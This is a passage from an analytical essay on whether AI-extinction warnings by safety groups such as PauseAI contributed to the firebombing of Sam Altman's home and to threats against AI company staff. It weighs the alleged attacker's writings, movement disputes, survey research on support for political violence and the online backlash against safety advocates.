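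He was less guarded elsewhere. In an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast The Last Invention, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. He also published six long Substack posts from January to March 2026. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he blamed the development of dangerous AI on "a few insecure men at the top". He urged readers to follow the spirit of two archetypes: the Martyr, who dies for his ideas, and the Warrior, who is "willing to kill too". He ended by hoping to meet them again "in a different life".

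In passages Duffy quotes, the FBI's criminal complaint describes a document the suspect was carrying when police arrested him. He had written about "the purported risk AI poses to humanity" and about killing Altman, and had listed names and addresses of apparent board members, chief executives and investors at AI companies. If that description is accurate, fear of AI was central to his stated motive, and Altman's first suspicion, that the New Yorker profile had something to do with the attack, looks doubtful.

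Transformer suggests how such a man might have reasoned by comparing the attack to the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of many. This is close to Krishnan's claim that violence is the logical outcome of believing in extinction. But in the passages of "A Eulogy for Man" that The Decoder reproduces, Moreno-Gama writes about courage and sacrifice, and doesn't argue that killing anyone would stop or even delay AI.

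His record can't show whether PauseAI's warnings moved him toward violence. He had been on the server for well over a year before the first known hint of violence. That timing fits slow radicalisation, but it also fits a recent mental illness in someone who had feared AI for years. His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently. Investigators would at least need to know what he believed before he joined.

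### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership around the beginning of September 2026, giving tone towards opponents as one reason. In an email, PauseAI rejected attacks on people's character and wrote that the movement would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". It believed that the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and it wanted to make changing sides easy. PauseAI had already argued after the attacks on Altman's home that respectful dialogue would lay the foundations for a pause.

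Elmore had defended her approach before the break. On 27 June she wrote that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". Two days later she wrote that everyone she had called out had made "a conscious deal with the devil". In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined Anthropic, a sellout and said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

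She does not see this as a quarrel between allies, because she thinks safety staff at Anthropic want to reach superintelligence safely but ignore who will control it. She likened that to a coup against everyone on Earth, and she wants elected governments to decide. She told Shapira that PauseAI US now focuses more on meeting elected officials than on protesting at company offices, and that she had moved to Washington for that reason.

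Volunteers and sympathisers disagreed about the break. One person wrote that Elmore's hostility had made them hesitate to join PauseAI's British branch, because they assumed the whole movement endorsed it. Others thought that harsh public judgements of AI company staff made it easier for people to voice similar ones. In its stated complaint, PauseAI objected to attacks on character and did not accuse PauseAI US of encouraging violence.

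### Do movements hold people back?

Kirchner's case counts against PauseAI's claim that organised, peaceful movements restrain people who would otherwise act alone. He had colleagues, a nonviolence policy and plenty of protests to organise, yet he reportedly gave up on nonviolence. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies political movements, told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for a movement to "produce a radical flank".

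But because Kirchner belonged to a group, other people noticed the change in him. They heard what he said, kept him away from the money and could tell the police whom to look for. A man planning an attack alone may have nobody who knows enough to report him. Kirchner's case is better evidence for PauseAI's claim than anything PauseAI offered, but it shows only that a group can raise the alarm, since nobody knows whether his colleagues talked him out of anything.

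For two years Moreno-Gama was in contact with exactly the kind of peaceful movement that PauseAI recommends, and people in both groups told him that they would not tolerate talk of violence. This seems to count against the claim, but other facts fit it better. He stayed at the edge of both groups, never joined a campaign, and may have acted alone, although in June the police were still looking for a possible helper. PauseAI could answer that he never really took part. The claim would then cover only people who become active, and they may be less inclined to violence in the first place.

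The successes would also be hard to see, because an angry volunteer who calms down and writes to Congress does not make the news. Two well-known failures don't show how many such volunteers there are. Researchers could survey newcomers to these groups over several years and compare the views on violence of those who become active with those of similar people who drift away. That would measure attitudes rather than attacks, which are too rare for such a study to track.

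Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English textile workers who fought the introduction of machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI, but that ignoring them can cause resentment and, at the margins, extremism. If he is right, a peaceful group that keeps losing may find it harder to keep its most impatient members. Kirchner complained that the movement was going too slowly.

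## Whether the charge is a smear and safety researchers are harassed

The known records of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama contain no message in which a safety group encouraged either man to hurt anyone. Defenders of the groups call the charge a smear. Some also say that hostility towards "doomers" and "decels" (decelerationists, people who want AI development slowed or stopped) puts safety researchers in danger.

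### The smear argument

Mowshowitz accuses officials and commentators of using one man's alleged crime to discredit lawful campaigners, and sometimes to demand censorship. He mentions someone who cited the risk of violence as a reason to end "non-expert activism". He thinks nobody is responsible for strangers who repeat a slogan or want the same policy, but that groups should look hard at their messages if violent people start echoing them.

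It is fair to call the charge a smear when it comes from Krishnan, whose only evidence was the title of a book, or from Weissmann, who offered no evidence. It is less fair to Weiss-Blatt, who explained how she thought the warnings led to violence and acknowledged that Elmore never advocates it. She may be wrong, but that alone would not make her accusation a smear.

Defenders also say that nobody could voice an important warning if any listener's crime counted against it. That rule would also silence opponents of abortion and of animal testing, since people who shared their views have bombed clinics and laboratories. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes said critics seem to believe either that a new technology can't possibly threaten humanity's existence, or that nobody may say so if it does. Yudkowsky mocks the same reasoning as an appeal to consequences, in which the belief that superintelligence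 would kill people must be false because someone could use it to argue for violence. Whether superintelligence would kill people doesn't depend on how a frightened reader might react to hearing about it.

The leaders of AI companies have issued the same warnings, both in their one-sentence statement of 2023 and elsewhere. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, quotes both in Tech Policy Press. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on making AI do what people intend and remains at the company, agreed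 that AI could kill humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Altman also has a far larger audience than PauseAI. Critics who blame only the activists could answer that activists name culprits and demand a halt, while executives promise to manage the danger. But Krishnan did not make that distinction in the post.

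### Foreseeable harm

Critics can answer that people bear some responsibility for effects they could have foreseen, even if they didn't intend them. One of Mowshowitz's readers made this point with a comparison to drunk drivers.

The comparison leaves out much of the reason for blaming drunk drivers. Driving drunk is quite likely to hurt someone, and the driver could have taken a taxi. A warning about extinction very rarely, if ever, leads to violence, and it is extremely valuable if true. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed "we are living in the end times". That would be about 100 million adults, hardly any of whom attack anyone because of it. Religious believers may be a poor comparison, though. Many think God is bringing about the end, and some look forward to it, whereas people who fear AI can look up the names of those building it.

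If warnings could foreseeably lead to violence, that is a better reason to take care than to keep quiet. The same reasoning applies to people outside the safety movement, including news outlets that publish a target's address, which is of much more practical use to an attacker than a forecast about AI. According to a post that Mowshowitz reprints, The San Francisco Standard printed Altman's address and a photograph of his house when it reported the gunfire near his home, two days after the firebombing.

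How much risk of violence a speaker may take also depends on whether the warning is right. Someone who is sure that AI can't cause extinction will see no benefit in the warning to justify even a tiny chance of violence, while someone who shares Hinton's estimate will think silence is far more dangerous. Weissmann's demand for silence is therefore hard to justify without arguing that the warnings are false.

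### Fear of technology and approval of violence

The best evidence for the charge comes from a 2026 article in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults (quoted by Abrams in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, 2026). Americans who are more afraid of technology also tend to be more supportive of political violence. "Robust" usually means that a result holds up when researchers change their statistical model, so a robust association can still be small.

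It also doesn't establish whether fear of technology leads people to approve of violence. Deep distrust of governments and large companies might cause both. Some violent movements also teach their members to hate technology, in which case the fear would come after the attraction to violence.

The larger problem for the charge is that fear of technology is not the same as belief in extinction risk. People fear technology because of their jobs, their children's phones, surveillance or the data centre down the road. Many people who expect AI to be catastrophic like technology in general and work in the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, joined a collective appeal. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says they were endorsing "pacing" AI development so that it does not spiral out of control. A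 scale of technological fear would probably miss many of these employees, and someone who only hates smartphones might score highly on it. To test Weiss-Blatt's claim, researchers would need to ask about extinction separately.

Approving of violence is also very different from committing it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026) analysed a national survey of 8,620 American adults from 2022. Depending on how strongly they identified with their party, between 35% and 50% of Republicans and about a quarter of Democrats thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. Fewer than 3% of all respondents said they were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose. Far fewer people ever do these things than say they would.

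The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* lists a preprint that found support for political violence in the United States had fallen in mid-2026. Reporters were describing a surge of threats against AI companies at the time, so the threats may come from a small number of people rather than from a public that is growing more violent.

### What extremism researchers say

Mauro Lubrano has found violent hostility to technology among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Their reasons differ, but according to GNET's summary they all believe that technology is a single "mega-machine" and that the only solution is to dismantle all of it. In August 2025, before the firebombing, *Anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2025) reported Lubrano's warning that job losses and other effects of AI might prompt anarchists and eco-terrorists to step up their efforts.

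The safety groups' aims differ from those of people who want to tear down industrial society. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would keep supervised data centres running. But Abrams's definition of anti-technology extremism covers more than Lubrano's three movements. It includes people whose only aim is to destroy one technology, such as AI, and it would include Moreno-Gama if the prosecution's account is right.

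Of these researchers, Abrams comes closest to supporting the charge. She drew the parallel with the Islamic State, and she thinks Moreno-Gama's belief in extinction led him to attack Altman. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat and to accept violence as a way of stopping it. This example is weaker than it looks, because the dead include the group's elderly landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and killing them did nothing to stop AI.

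Abrams directs most of her criticism at the industry. Her examples of apocalyptic talk come mainly from executives and investors, including Peter Thiel, who gave a series of lectures about the Antichrist and Armageddon. She wants companies to be open about risks but to describe them soberly. Nolan likewise wrote that AI laboratories often fuel the backlash themselves, after years of telling the public that their products could help people build bioweapons, cause mass unemployment and possibly end humanity.

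Other researchers blame the industry's optimism, arguing in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is disruptive and inevitable. This is plausible, because someone who believes that no vote or protest can change the outcome has less reason to bother with either. If so, PauseAI's insistence that governments can still stop superintelligence might make its followers less desperate. Both this theory and Weiss-Blatt's are guesses about how listeners react. One experiment could test both by comparing the effects of an extinction warning with those of a speech about AI's inevitability.

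Several accounts of the violence attribute little of it to fear of extinction. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, extends Lubrano's work and traces grievances about AI to lost jobs, the power of institutions and decisions that nobody can challenge. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* blames disputes over data centres, close ties between technology companies and the government, and fear of AI's social effects. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* mentions an Italian Instagram influencer whom police arrested over alleged plans for attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign against industrial society killed three people. Mowshowitz predicts that over the next several years most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with extinction.

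### Taunts and "a form of murder"

After the firebombing, some people mocked safety advocates for condemning it. One asked Elmore why, if stopping AI was so important, she didn't "go bomb a data center". Another told advocates to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. A third said he would rather look like a dangerous radical than a "feckless and insincere grifter". Yudkowsky started a thread to collect such posts, and Mowshowitz reprinted many of them.

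Mowshowitz regards the taunts as a trap, because critics can call advocates dangerous if they endorse violence and insincere if they reject it. Another poster called the taunts "a bad faith attempt to elicit a desirable mistake". Yudkowsky similarly thinks that opponents of regulation want the danger of extinction to have unacceptable implications, so they insist that other people must find violence useful even though they don't find it useful themselves. He admits that some people with no obvious political motive make the same mistake, and he doesn't know why.

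Most of these posters were probably trying to win an argument about sincerity. But their posts are much closer to urging violence than anything Krishnan quoted. A reader already convinced that AI will kill his family learns from them that only a coward would stay peaceful. If speakers must consider their most unstable listeners, as Weiss-Blatt says, so must people who write taunts. Moreno-Gama also seems to have worried about sincerity. According to the criminal complaint, he wrote that he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". That doesn't mean taunts influenced him, and many in the collection were replies to condemnations of his attack, so they came too late to do so.

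Accelerationists also have a moral argument that could be used against safety advocates. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposed, but wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and did not call for violence.

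By Krishnan's reasoning, this disclaimer should count for little. If believing that AI companies will kill everyone leads logically to violence, so does believing that people who delay AI are murdering the sick. Violence doesn't follow from either belief without further premises. But by Mowshowitz's distinction between forecasts and blame, calling delay "murder" is more inflammatory than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

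Mowshowitz says that some accelerationists have gone further and threatened or called for violence against people who oppose AI. His clearest example is a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote, "One investor today called for violence against me." Marcus doesn't name or quote the investor in the post, so readers can't judge whether the remark was a real threat or an ugly joke. Marcus is best known for arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and the investor might have been angry about that rather than about his views on extinction.

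### The backlash of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread that had 173 million views by the time Tyler Johnston analysed the response to it. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies. He published his findings in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had appeared before, and all spiked just after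 Coxon resigned.

Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups the industry funds. They included Andreessen's firm and Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that opposes regulation. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston also names active critics with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who think the danger is hype.

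This is useful evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so his figures don't measure what share of all criticism came from the industry. Hundreds of people may also post about the same subject in the same week just because a thread about it has gone viral. Johnston has an interest too, since he campaigns against some of the companies involved, although he concedes that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism.

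His analysis provides little evidence about violence because he counted criticism, much of it ordinary political argument, and did not measure threats. The posts date from five months after the firebombing, so they can't show that anyone organised the accusations made in April. Calling METR biased or effective altruism a cult may be unfair, but it isn't harassment unless people direct it persistently at particular individuals.

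### Threats against AI company staff

There is firmer evidence of threats against people who work at AI companies. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) examined police and incident records for the Wall Street Journal investigation *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* and found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin its employees' children.

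These threats were frightening, but they are poor evidence against the safety groups. The man in the lobby presented himself as giving a warning. The job applicant described his threat as punishment for an alleged theft, which has nothing to do with extinction. Of the April incidents that Ellis and colleagues describe, only the firebombing is clearly linked to fear of extinction, through writings that police say they found on the suspect.

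Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments around the country, according to The American Prospect. It also uses an alert service to follow protests, and once rerouted a visiting executive to a hotel's service entrance after learning that a demonstration would start early. These precautions are sensible, but lawful campaigners will have good reason to complain if companies and police begin to treat demonstrators like people who make death threats.

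The two accusations should meet the same standard. An accuser should identify a threat or attack and its target, and show that the rhetoric influenced the person responsible. The firebombing was an attack with a known target, and the suspect's fear of AI is well documented, but there is little documentation of how any safety group's words affected him. Marcus's post identifies a target and reports a call for violence, but gives neither the wording nor a motive. The taunts told advocates to attack other people and did not threaten the advocates. None of this evidence links a threat to the words "doomer" or "decel", so the claim that such labels endanger safety researchers has even less support than the claim that extinction warnings endanger executives.

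Part of that difference may come from who keeps records. Anthropic and OpenAI have guards, security teams and regular contact with the police, while a researcher at a small nonprofit may delete a vicious message and tell nobody. Safety organisations could log threats, keep the original messages and publish yearly totals.

Many safety researchers work at the companies under threat. Anthropic's alignment scientists use the same lobby as its executives, and a threat against its employees' children includes theirs. The best-documented danger to safety researchers therefore comes from people angry at AI companies, not from people who call the researchers doomers.
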